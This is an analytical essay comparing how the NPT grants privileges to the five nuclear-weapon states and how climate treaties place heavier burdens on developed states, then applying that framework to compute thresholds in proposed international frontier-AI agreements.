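# Privileges for Capable States in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Burdens for Capable States in Climate Law, and What an AI Treaty Would Resemble

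## What is the difference between giving capable states privileges and giving them burdens?

A treaty normally gives all its parties the same rights and duties. Lawyers call exceptions to this rule "differential treatment." Two of the most widely joined treaty systems in the world depend on such exceptions, but use them in opposite ways. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids all its other parties to have them. The United Nations climate treaties place heavier burdens on rich industrial states than on poor ones. Researchers have published drafts of a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence, a technology in which a few states are well ahead of the rest. Anyone who drafts such a treaty has to decide how to treat those few states.

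### The two treaty systems

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Article IX, as printed in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that condition. All other parties, the non-nuclear-weapon states, promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate towards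 disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and because the date is fixed, they could do so only by giving up their weapons. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

Climate law rests on three agreements. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit the next month, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Article 3, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, contains the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states must act, but in proportion to their responsibility and means, and developed countries "should take the lead". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in force from 2005, set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, on average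 five per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, according to the climate secretariat's archived page *Kyoto Protocol*. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party instead writes its own pledge. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, and the UNFCCC's status page *Paris Agreement* lists 194 of the Convention's 198 parties as members.

The United States is no longer among the 194. Its withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the other parties. A second UN notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the country will leave the Convention itself.

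### Freer than the common rule, or more heavily bound

The usual definitions of differential treatment come from environmental law and assume that the weaker state benefits. Magraw, a legal scholar writing on developing countries, calls treatment differential when a norm "on its face" sets different, presumably more advantageous, standards for them. Cullet, in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, regards it as a means of reducing inequality and traces it to decolonisation, which brought many poor new states into a legal order built on the fiction that all states are equal. The NPT is also differential on its face, but it favours the strong. A definition that covers both kinds of treaty has to leave open which states benefit, and a further test is needed to determine that.

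A capable state has a privilege if a treaty leaves it freer than a single rule for all parties would, either because it may do what others may not or because it is exempt from checks that others accept. It has a burden if the treaty binds it more heavily than that rule would, through deeper cuts, earlier deadlines or payments.

The sensible baseline for identifying privileges and burdens is the rule that the treaty already applies to a party with no special status. In the NPT, that is a ban on nuclear weapons, with inspection. Under Kyoto, it is a general duty to report emissions and plan to reduce them, without a numerical target. A critic of Kyoto might instead start from the idea that every state should have had a target, and say that the treaty excused developing countries. On either account, industrial states have heavier obligations than developing ones.

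A treaty distributes several things at once, so the test must cover each of them. The entries below follow the NPT's text and, for climate law, Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, and Wewerinke-Singh and Mead (2025), in *Regime Interaction and Interpretation*.

| | Nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | Developed states under the climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| What a state may do | May keep nuclear weapons (privilege) | Must meet targets under Kyoto; should lead with economy-wide cuts under Paris (burden) |
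| Who inspects it | No treaty duty to accept safeguards (privilege) | Reports without the allowances that the poorest states and small islands get (burden) |
| Who decides | No amendment passes without all five (privilege) | Sets its own pledge under Paris, as every party does (neither) |
| Who pays | Shares peaceful nuclear technology, as do other parties able to help (light burden) | Supports developing countries (burden) |
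| When duties begin | No deadline for disarmament, while others had 180 days to open safeguards talks (privilege) | Acts first (burden) |

The rows do not all point the same way. Article IV of the NPT puts a duty to help on parties "in a position to do so", which in practice includes the five, and Article V obliges nuclear-weapon states to offer the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without charging for research. The amendment rule is also a little less exclusive than the table suggests. An amendment needs the vote of every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time, so other states share the veto while they hold a seat, though the five hold it permanently. The NPT is still not a treaty of burdens, because a state that may keep its arsenal gains far more than it loses by helping a neighbour with reactors. The test gives a direction for each row, but judging the treaty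 as a whole requires an argument about which rows matter most.

The word "burden" has some legal standing. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the climate principle reflects a need to distribute the "burdens" of climate obligations equitably. Rajamani notes that neither "distribute" nor "burdens" occurs in any of the three climate treaties. The singular does occur in Article 3 of the Convention, which protects developing countries that would have to bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden". The Court said the distribution should take into account past and present emissions as well as capability, among other factors. A climate duty can therefore rest on what a state has done, on its capability, or on both. Past emissions are a reason to require more of a state under climate law, whereas a past test explosion gives a state more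 freedom under the NPT.

### Equal words, unequal effects

So far the test has looked at the wording of treaties, but a rule worded identically for everyone can still affect parties unequally. The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished "equality in law" from "equality in law and in fact" in *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935), an advisory opinion on whether Albania had to let minorities run private schools. Kiss (1986) makes the general point in *Le concept d'égalité* that applying an even policy to unequal parties can itself produce inequality.

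In an invented case, two states, Norland and Sudia, join a treaty on an industrial gas. Norland emits 400 units a year and Sudia emits 10. The treaty's only rule is that no party may emit more than 100 units a year. Norland has to cut its emissions by three-quarters, while Sudia could increase its emissions tenfold and still comply. Although the rule is the same for both, it places a burden on the more capable state.

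A different rule might say that no party may emit more than it did last year. This rule also has the same wording for both states, but it lets Norland keep its 400 units and holds Sudia at 10 for as long as the treaty lasts, which gives Norland a privilege. Lawyers call this grandfathering, which means setting a state's entitlement by what it already had or did when the rule was made. The NPT does this openly through its cutoff date, but a freeze can do it without naming or classifying any state.

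How unequal a rule is also depends on what one measures. Under the cap of 100 units, Norland gives up far more than Sudia, yet both end with the same allowance. Norland's industry will rightly complain about the larger cut, and Sudia's diplomats will rightly point to the equal allowance. Formal inequality is visible in the treaty's text, but effective inequality depends on where each state stood when the rule took effect, so it can change as states grow even if the text stays the same.

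### Legitimacy, and how to see it leaving

Unequal rules may be worth having, but they can have serious drawbacks, including a loss of legitimacy. A treaty is legitimate, in the sense used here, to the extent that its parties go along with it because they think it acceptable, and not only because leaving would hurt them. It loses legitimacy when parties accept it less willingly because they think a rule is unfair.

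Legitimacy differs from effectiveness, which is whether the treaty achieves its purpose. Good inspectors and the fear of sanctions could keep nuclear weapons from spreading even if most states resented the NPT. A climate agreement that demanded nothing could be popular everywhere and cut no emissions. Over longer periods the two affect each other, or at least officials fear that they do. According to the United Nations, its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the five nuclear-weapon states after the NPT's 2026 review conference that they were wrong to assume others would keep their non-proliferation promises if the five neglected disarmament.

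Justice is a separate matter, because it depends on whether a rule is fair, not on whether states believe it is. In a dispute Cullet describes, the philosopher John Rawls held that once every people has a decent government, justice gives no further reason to narrow the wealth gap between them. The lawyer Christopher Stone asked why, even if the rich do owe the poor something, they should meet that obligation by exempting the poor from efficient environmental standards when they could simply give aid. Cullet replies that neither man addresses the need for international law to remain legitimate in the eyes of most of the world's countries and people. This leaves Stone's question about justice largely unanswered, but it does show that a treaty could follow his advice, be fully defensible in theory, and still fail to win over the states whose consent it needs.

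Acceptance is a state of mind, and governments do not report theirs reliably. What outsiders can observe is conduct:

- States refuse to join, or stay outside for decades.
- Parties refuse new duties, or block agreement at the conferences that review the old ones.
- Dissatisfied states write a rival treaty, as the authors of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did.
- Parties leave, or prepare to leave.

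High membership is weaker evidence of support for a treaty's principles than it appears. Cullet says that differential treatment serves partly to entice poorer states into environmental agreements, and a state can join for the terms on offer without endorsing the principle behind them. Although the NPT has 191 parties, its last three review conferences all ended without a consensus document.

Each of these signs can also have causes other than unfairness. According to the United Nations account of the 2026 conference, it finally broke down because of divisions over how to mention Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2026 a committee chairman in Iran's parliament said that bills to leave the NPT were ready, while the foreign ministry said it knew of no decision to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* ("Iran is ready to leave the NPT, parliament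 says"). Iran had by then been attacked twice, according to its own delegate, and a state in that position may have reasons to leave that a fairer treaty would not remove. A refusal or an exit therefore counts as a loss of legitimacy only to the extent that the states concerned complain of unequal treatment and their conduct fits the complaint.

States that are denied privileges would probably object to the first pattern, while objections to the second would come from the states that carry the burdens. The states that carry burdens are few, but they are rich and hard to replace. Carbon Brief describes the United States as the first and only country to announce that it wants to leave the climate convention.

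### Frontier AI, training compute and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes whenever someone builds a better model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that the term has no single agreed legal definition.

Lawmakers want something they can count, and most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute, faces closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶.

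*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, estimates that 10²² FLOP would occupy 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) for about a week. By the same arithmetic, the EU's figure would occupy 16,000 of them for about a week, so a hobbyist would not reach it by accident.

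Proposals for international AI agreements differ on what happens to training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight such proposals, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the eight give figures, and their strict limits vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

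Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and the institute's draft acknowledges that its drafters would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, frontier models in three years would use 64 times as much compute as a fixed threshold set at today's frontier. The same paper notes that existing rules rely on developers' self-reported figures. Developers can also get more out of a smaller model by using more compute when it runs, and none of the threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to doing so.

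A compute threshold is the same for every party, so it formally treats Norland and Sudia alike, but at first it will affect only states whose companies train models at that scale. If crossing the threshold obliges those states to report and admit inspectors, they carry a burden. If the treaty bans new training above the threshold but leaves existing models in use, the leading states have a privilege, because they keep models that nobody else may build. By the institute's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

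## What does the NPT allow five states that it denies to the rest?

The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons under the NPT because its ban on acquiring them applies only to other states, although the treaty does not explicitly permit any state to own them. Similarly, the five are free from compulsory inspection because the treaty requires it only of the others. Their veto over amendments is the only one of these privileges that the treaty grants explicitly.

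### Possession

Under Article I, in the text that UNODA publishes, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever". It also undertakes not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Read literally, the article bars the United States from giving Britain a warhead but not from helping Britain design one. Even the ban on transfers among the five has needed defending. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025), a legal study from the University of Auckland, reports that Sri Lanka asked the 1985 review conference to put on record that Article I rules out such transfers.

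Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to build or obtain a nuclear weapon or any other nuclear explosive, and not to ask for or accept help in building one. The five nuclear-weapon states make no equivalent promise. Neither Article I nor Article II limits how many warheads they have or stops them from building better ones. Only the Article VI duty to negotiate on disarmament applies to the weapons they keep.

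Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty recognises a right of the five to possess nuclear weapons. On one reading it does, since Article I forbids them to transfer such weapons, which implies that they have them, and Article IX defines the five by their having built and exploded one. Hamidi argues that this legal distinction makes possession legitimate for some states and not for others. Hood also describes a right, but a temporary one because of Article VI. On a stricter reading, the five have no right to possess the weapons and merely fall outside a ban.

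The stricter reading, that the NPT gives the five no right to their arsenals, fits the words better because the drafters stated rights explicitly elsewhere. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, Article VII the right of any group of states to make regional treaties against nuclear weapons, and Article X the right to withdraw. All three belong to every party. The difference between the readings would matter if a later rule banned nuclear weapons for everyone, because that rule would conflict with the NPT only if the NPT gave the five a right to their arsenals. For the other parties, the immediate result is the same on both readings, since Article II bars them from making or acquiring nuclear weapons.

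The NPT does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states every military use of nuclear energy. Article II bans nuclear explosive devices, and compulsory inspection covers "peaceful nuclear activities", so a reactor that powers a warship is neither banned nor subject to compulsory inspection. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), in its yearly survey of disarmament, records Iran's argument that the treaty leaves non-nuclear-weapon states free to run such reactors. Few of these states could afford nuclear-powered warships, but Australia expects three American nuclear-powered submarines in the early 2030s, and Brazil is building its own. China has attacked the Australian plan as a serious danger to the non-proliferation system.

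### Inspection

Article IV gives all parties the right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", but the treaty requires inspections only for states without nuclear weapons. New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* describes the treaty as a deal in which those states could develop nuclear power, under international inspection, in return for renouncing the bomb.

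Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all relevant nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it carries them out. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Article III also bars every party from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will cover the material. This condition does not apply to supplies for the five nuclear-weapon states.

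The first serious protest against this came from industrial allies of the United States, whose concerns were commercial. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while American and British competitors faced neither risk. Negotiators tried to write safeguards for nuclear-weapon states into the treaty and failed. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers helped win over the industrial states, according to a history by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. All five nuclear-weapon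 states now have "voluntary offer agreements" of this kind.

The American agreement, in force since December 1980, works in three steps:

1. The United States draws up a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance.
2. The IAEA chooses from the list the places where it wants to apply safeguards.
3. At those places its inspectors follow the procedures they use at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states.

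The United States may, however, remove a facility from the list if the facility becomes associated with national security work. It may also move nuclear material from a safeguarded facility to any location, including one that inspectors cannot enter.

Inspectors therefore check in Japan that no material goes to weapons, and in the United States that no material has left safeguards except as the agreement allows. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that material in the five states' selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A non-nuclear-weapon state may not withdraw material to make a bomb.

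The inspections are also sparse. In the early 1970s, officials realised that the United States and Britain were offering as many facilities for inspection as all the non-nuclear-weapon states had combined. Full inspection would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. A group of non-nuclear-weapon states led by Australia proposed that inspectors concentrate on plants that had advanced designs or mattered to international competition. The NRC, the American civilian nuclear regulator, reports that more than 250 facilities it licenses have been on the list since the agreement took effect and that the IAEA has inspected twelve. Those figures exclude government sites, where the United States has put some surplus weapons material under safeguards since 1993.

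Accounts of the purpose of these agreements differ. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) presents them as a response to concern that the treaty is discriminatory. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives the narrower aim of easing fears of commercial disadvantage. The preamble of the American agreement supports the regulator's account. The commercial aim also explains why Australia and its partners could accept so few inspections. They wanted their industries to compete on fair terms, and nobody expected the inspections to stop the United States from making bombs, which the treaty allowed.

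Nuclear-weapon states also have more freedom under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in 1997. A non-nuclear-weapon state that decides to conclude a protocol must accept every provision, while a nuclear-weapon state may choose which measures to accept, according to the IAEA's guide to safeguards agreements. China and Russia chose protocols without "complementary access", which means visits beyond routine inspections, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace.

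### Amendment, the closed list and the way out

Article VIII gives each of the five nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments at two stages. All five must vote for an amendment, and it enters into force for no one until all five have ratified it. One of these governments could therefore vote for an amendment that its own legislature later blocks. Once in force, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so even without a veto, the majority could not use this article to impose a new duty on an unwilling nuclear-weapon state. With the veto, any one of the five can also stop the other parties from amending the treaty among themselves.

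Article X left the treaty's lifespan to a conference, to be held twenty-five years after entry into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether the NPT should continue indefinitely or for fixed periods. The five had no special power over that decision, and the non-nuclear-weapon states could have outvoted them many times over. The parties chose indefinite extension in 1995, and the treaty does not provide for a second vote.

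Article IX limits the privileged group to states that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. That date was already eighteen months past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could still qualify by testing a weapon. Hamidi observes that the definition freezes material reality at one moment in history. A nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its last warhead would therefore keep its status, and Article II would not stop it from rebuilding. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its weapons and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it may not rebuild them while it remains a party. Opening the group to a sixth state would require an amendment, which any of the five could block.

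Every party has the same right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Leaving would free a non-nuclear-weapon state from the treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons, whereas a nuclear-weapon state, which is not under that ban, would mainly gain the freedom to transfer its weapons to others. All five nuclear-weapon states also have a permanent seat and a veto on the Council that receives the notice.

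### China and India under the same treaty

China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. China took no part in negotiating the NPT and joined only in 1992, but the delay did not affect its status because Article IX bases that status on the date of the test. India helped negotiate the treaty but did not join. India and France both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, according to the record the IAEA printed. France had tested in 1960, so it could still join later on the same terms as China.

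| | China, as a party | India, if it became a party |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Weapons it already has | May keep them, with no limit on numbers | Must dismantle them |
| New weapons | Articles I and II leave it free to build them | May not build or acquire them |
| Inspection | At facilities that it offers and the IAEA selects | On all nuclear material in peaceful use |
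| Amendments | Permanent veto | Veto only while it sits on the IAEA's Board |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |

India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, but that label would not exempt such a device if India joined the NPT, because Article II covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. India would have to give up its weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* confirms, and stop making more. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that India is thought to be producing both highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium. China faces light inspections by comparison. In 2019 the IAEA listed a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant in China as under safeguards or holding safeguarded material, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace.

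India accepts some inspection even though it has not joined the treaty. It has an agreement covering specified facilities and items, and an additional protocol (IAEA, 2024). Under this type of agreement, a state promises not to use the listed items for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose. The five nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from their voluntary arrangements, so India has accepted a stricter rule at its inspected sites than China, which is a party to the treaty.

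When the treaty opened for signature, the cut-off date separated states that had tested a nuclear weapon from states that had not. It now separates China from India, although both have nuclear arsenals, and nothing India does can make it one of the five. A defender of the rule would reply that this is its purpose, because a state that could earn the privilege by testing would have a reason to test.

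### Allies that host American weapons

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in five non-nuclear-weapon states (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) under arrangements that go back to 1954. American forces hold the weapons in peacetime. In a war, NATO policy would allow the host countries' forces to receive authority to use them, and those forces train for it. Russia began a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023. Parties to the treaty have argued for decades about whether this practice, known as nuclear sharing, breaks Articles I and II.

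The dispute is over the meaning of "transfer" and "control". NATO governments hold that a transfer happens only when control passes along with the weapon, so they consider it lawful to store American bombs in Germany under American guard. The United States also argues that the NPT would no longer apply once a decision to go to war had been made, which would cover a German pilot taking off with one of the bombs. Many other parties hold that stationing and training already count as transfer, and that a say in nuclear planning gives allies a share of control.

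Hood traces the ambiguity to the drafting. Western governments wanted a text that stopped allies only from gaining the power to fire nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet Union wanted to keep allies from handling the weapons but could accept stationing them on allied territory, and the non-aligned states wanted no movement of weapons. Washington and Moscow settled the wording in 1966 and 1967, and the American drafters chose terms that each side could read in its own way. An American briefing paper of March 1967, now in the National Security Archive, predicted that the Soviets would understand the American reading but would not endorse it in public. The United States did not publish that reading until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat later confirmed that his country had signed without knowing of it.

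Hood concludes from this record that the treaty still applies in war, so handing weapons to allied forces in a war would breach it. She finds that the text, the negotiating record and later practice do not settle whether the treaty allows stationing, training and joint planning. She suggests that opponents would do better to criticise nuclear sharing as a failure to move towards disarmament under Article VI. Mika Hayashi, by contrast, concluded in 2021 that the NPT permits NATO's arrangements. Hood objects that Hayashi relied on secondary accounts of the talks, which centred on the two superpowers, and looked at state practice only from 1995 onwards.

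Hood's point about war is persuasive where it rests on Article X. That article lets parties leave over extraordinary events with three months' notice, so it is hard to read the treaty as automatically ceasing to apply when war begins. Her other support, a 1985 conference declaration that the parties must prevent proliferation "under any circumstances", is weaker. NATO members joined that consensus and kept their arrangements, and Hood treats the same document as equivocal where it seems to approve of sharing. Governments' statements are not much of a guide either. Russia called NATO's practice a "blatant violation" in 2015, but when it made its own arrangement with Belarus in 2023, President Putin defended it by pointing to the American practice.

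India had objected to the idea during the 1966 negotiations. "There cannot be three categories of nations," its delegate said, meaning nuclear states, their allies and everyone else. Sharing has produced something close to those three categories. The host countries may not own a nuclear weapon, but they are trained to help use one and have a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. States without a nuclear-armed ally get neither under the NPT. Hood reports that Japan and South Korea are strongly interested in similar arrangements.

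## What did the nuclear-weapon states promise in Article VI, and have they kept it?

Article VI is the only article of the NPT about disarmament, and it is one sentence long. It commits the parties to negotiate, but lawyers still disagree about whether it commits them to anything more.

### The wording

Article VI, as published by UNODA, applies to "each of the Parties to the Treaty", so it binds states without nuclear weapons, such as Finland and Fiji, as much as it binds Russia. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race, measures towards nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on "general and complete disarmament". Diplomats use that last phrase to mean that states keep only the forces they need for order at home.

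Article VI's only reference to time, "at an early date", applies to ending the arms race. The article sets no date for nuclear disarmament or for the treaty on general and complete disarmament. The drafters did set deadlines for the inspection agreements under Article III.

The preamble, however, describes the elimination of nuclear arsenals as happening "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, infers that the nuclear-weapon states need not give up all their nuclear weapons before everyone else disarms too, and that international tension has to ease first. Christopher Ford later directed policy on weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council, and his article defends the American record. Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI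 of the Treaty*, replies that Article VI sets no order among its three subjects, except that ending the arms race is more urgent. Roscini is more persuasive, because a preamble can help to explain an article but cannot easily add a condition that the article leaves out.

### How the duty spread to every party

Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, believes that the drafters weakened the nuclear-weapon states' duty. He writes in *Common Responsibilities in the NPT* that a UN resolution sponsored by Ireland in 1961 gave those states the primary obligation for disarmament and non-proliferation, and that the drafters "deliberately blurred" it.

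The record supports him only in part. Ireland's first draft called on "the nuclear Powers" to do their best to conclude an agreement under which they would not give nuclear weapons to other states, and the others would not accept or make them. The Irish diplomat Ronan reported this to Dublin in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961). Ireland therefore gave the nuclear powers the main responsibility for producing a non-proliferation treaty but did not ask them to disarm. According to the Wilson Center, the General Assembly adopted a version of the text by acclamation, which let Ireland sidestep French objections.

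Disarmament entered the treaty talks at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. India and Sweden wanted a package that tied non-proliferation to a nuclear test ban, an end to the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need) and cuts in existing arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that such a package would make any treaty impossible. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015) notes that the identical drafts the two superpowers introduced in August 1967 contained nothing like Article VI.

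American officials knew it would be hard to persuade other states to accept this. Their memoranda record a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" among those states, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article that would have obliged the nuclear-weapon states to pursue several named agreements in good faith. The superpowers kept the words about good faith, dropped the named agreements and extended the duty to every party. Their new article appeared in the drafts of 18 January 1968 and took its final form on 11 March.

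The blurring that Dhanapala describes therefore happened to Mexico's proposal in the winter of 1967–68, not to Ireland's resolution. The earlier idea partly survives in the draft resolution with which the United Nations commended the finished treaty. It called on the Geneva committee and "the nuclear-weapon States" to pursue negotiations urgently, but this request was not binding.

The other governments knew the text was weaker when they accepted it. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called the article an "imperfect obligation" and said that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing any treaty at all. Sweden's Alva Myrdal conceded that states could hardly make a legal commitment to reach agreements. India did not accept this argument and stayed out of the treaty. But the nuclear powers had also encouraged the other states to expect results. The British minister Fred Mulley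 told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

### To negotiate or to conclude

The International Court of Justice (1996) gave an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on that question, and the president's casting vote decided it. But all fourteen agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those talks "to a conclusion". In its reasoning, the Court called this a "twofold obligation" and said that Article VI requires "a precise result". *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes this finding as common legal ground between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

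Ford rejects the Court's view that Article VI creates a duty to conclude an agreement. He points out that nobody had asked the Court to interpret Article VI and that its advisory opinions do not bind states. He also argues that the drafters wrote firm duties in Articles I to III but chose "pursue" in Article VI. His best argument is that such a duty could put a government in breach through no fault of its own. If Washington offered serious terms and Moscow walked out, both would be in breach, although only Moscow had behaved badly.

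Roscini thinks the nuclear-weapon states have done little to carry out their later promises, yet he agrees with Ford that the text of Article VI does not require agreement. He cites a 1931 opinion on a railway dispute between Lithuania and Poland, in which the Court's predecessor held that a duty to negotiate does not imply a duty to agree. But he shows from other cases that a state breaches a duty to negotiate if it breaks off talks without justification, causes abnormal delays, or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals. Talks are not meaningful if one side will not contemplate any change to its own position. Courts presume good faith, but evidence can rebut the presumption.

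The narrower reading is better, because Myrdal's concession would make little sense if the article already obliged states to reach agreement, and the Court did not discuss the drafting history when it found such a duty. The choice matters less than the length of the argument suggests, since under both readings a state must negotiate with the aim of disarming. Ford goes further than his reading requires when he says that even a complete absence of negotiations need not put any single state in breach. That is fair to a government that cannot find a willing partner, but it is a weak excuse when all five governments decline to start negotiating.

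Lawyers also disagree about which talks satisfy Article VI. At a debate hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the law professor Daniel Joyner argued that arms control, which limits or reduces arsenals, differs from disarmament, so the five had breached Article VI despite decades of treaties. Ford disagreed. Roscini takes a middle position, that arms control counts if it begins an honest process towards zero, but not if states use it to put off disarmament indefinitely. His test fits the words "effective measures relating to" better than Joyner's, since a partial cut can relate to disarmament. But it requires a judge to decide what governments intended.

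### The Marshall Islands in court

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, tried to obtain such a judgment. In April 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states. The Court can hear a case only if the respondent consents. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to appear. Because India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, the Marshall Islands had to argue that the duty to disarm binds every state as customary law. Roscini doubts this, since the states outside the treaty do not act as if the duty bound them. Of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, only Britain therefore had to answer a claim under Article VI itself.

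On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed all three of the Marshall Islands' cases before reaching the merits, so it did not rule on whether Britain had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country's earlier statements had not made the respondents aware of an opposing claim. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

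A government could fix that defect by sending a formal complaint before it sues. This would no longer be enough against Britain, because its declaration of 22 February 2017 on the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part.

### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The parties have added to Article VI three times through conference documents, without amending the treaty. In 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely, they adopted principles for disarmament that called for a test ban by 1996. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen "practical steps", which included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament, that repeated that undertaking.

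| Commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests (1995), and its early entry into force (2000, 2010) | States signed it in 1996, but it is not in force. Nine states have still to ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. |
| Talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons (1995, 2000, 2010) | Talks had not begun by 2015. |
| Entry into force of START II, a treaty on US and Russian missiles (2000) | It never entered into force. |
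| Complete elimination of arsenals (2000, 2010) | All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. |

The test-ban entry follows Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, and the fissile-material entry follows Harries. The information on modernisation comes from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes a yearly count of nuclear weapons.

These promises have uncertain legal force. Joyner has suggested that documents of this kind may be "subsequent agreements", which judges must consider when interpreting a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If he is right, the thirteen steps define the "effective measures" of Article VI. Ford answers that the parties put the steps in a report and gave no sign that they meant to bind themselves. The United States had withdrawn its support for the steps by 2003.

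Ford is probably right that, as a matter of law, carrying out the steps is evidence of good faith, but failure to commit to all of them does not prove a breach. Still, a state that abandons most of what it agreed to do needs other evidence of its good faith, and the evidence usually offered is the fall in the number of warheads.

### Warheads and negotiations

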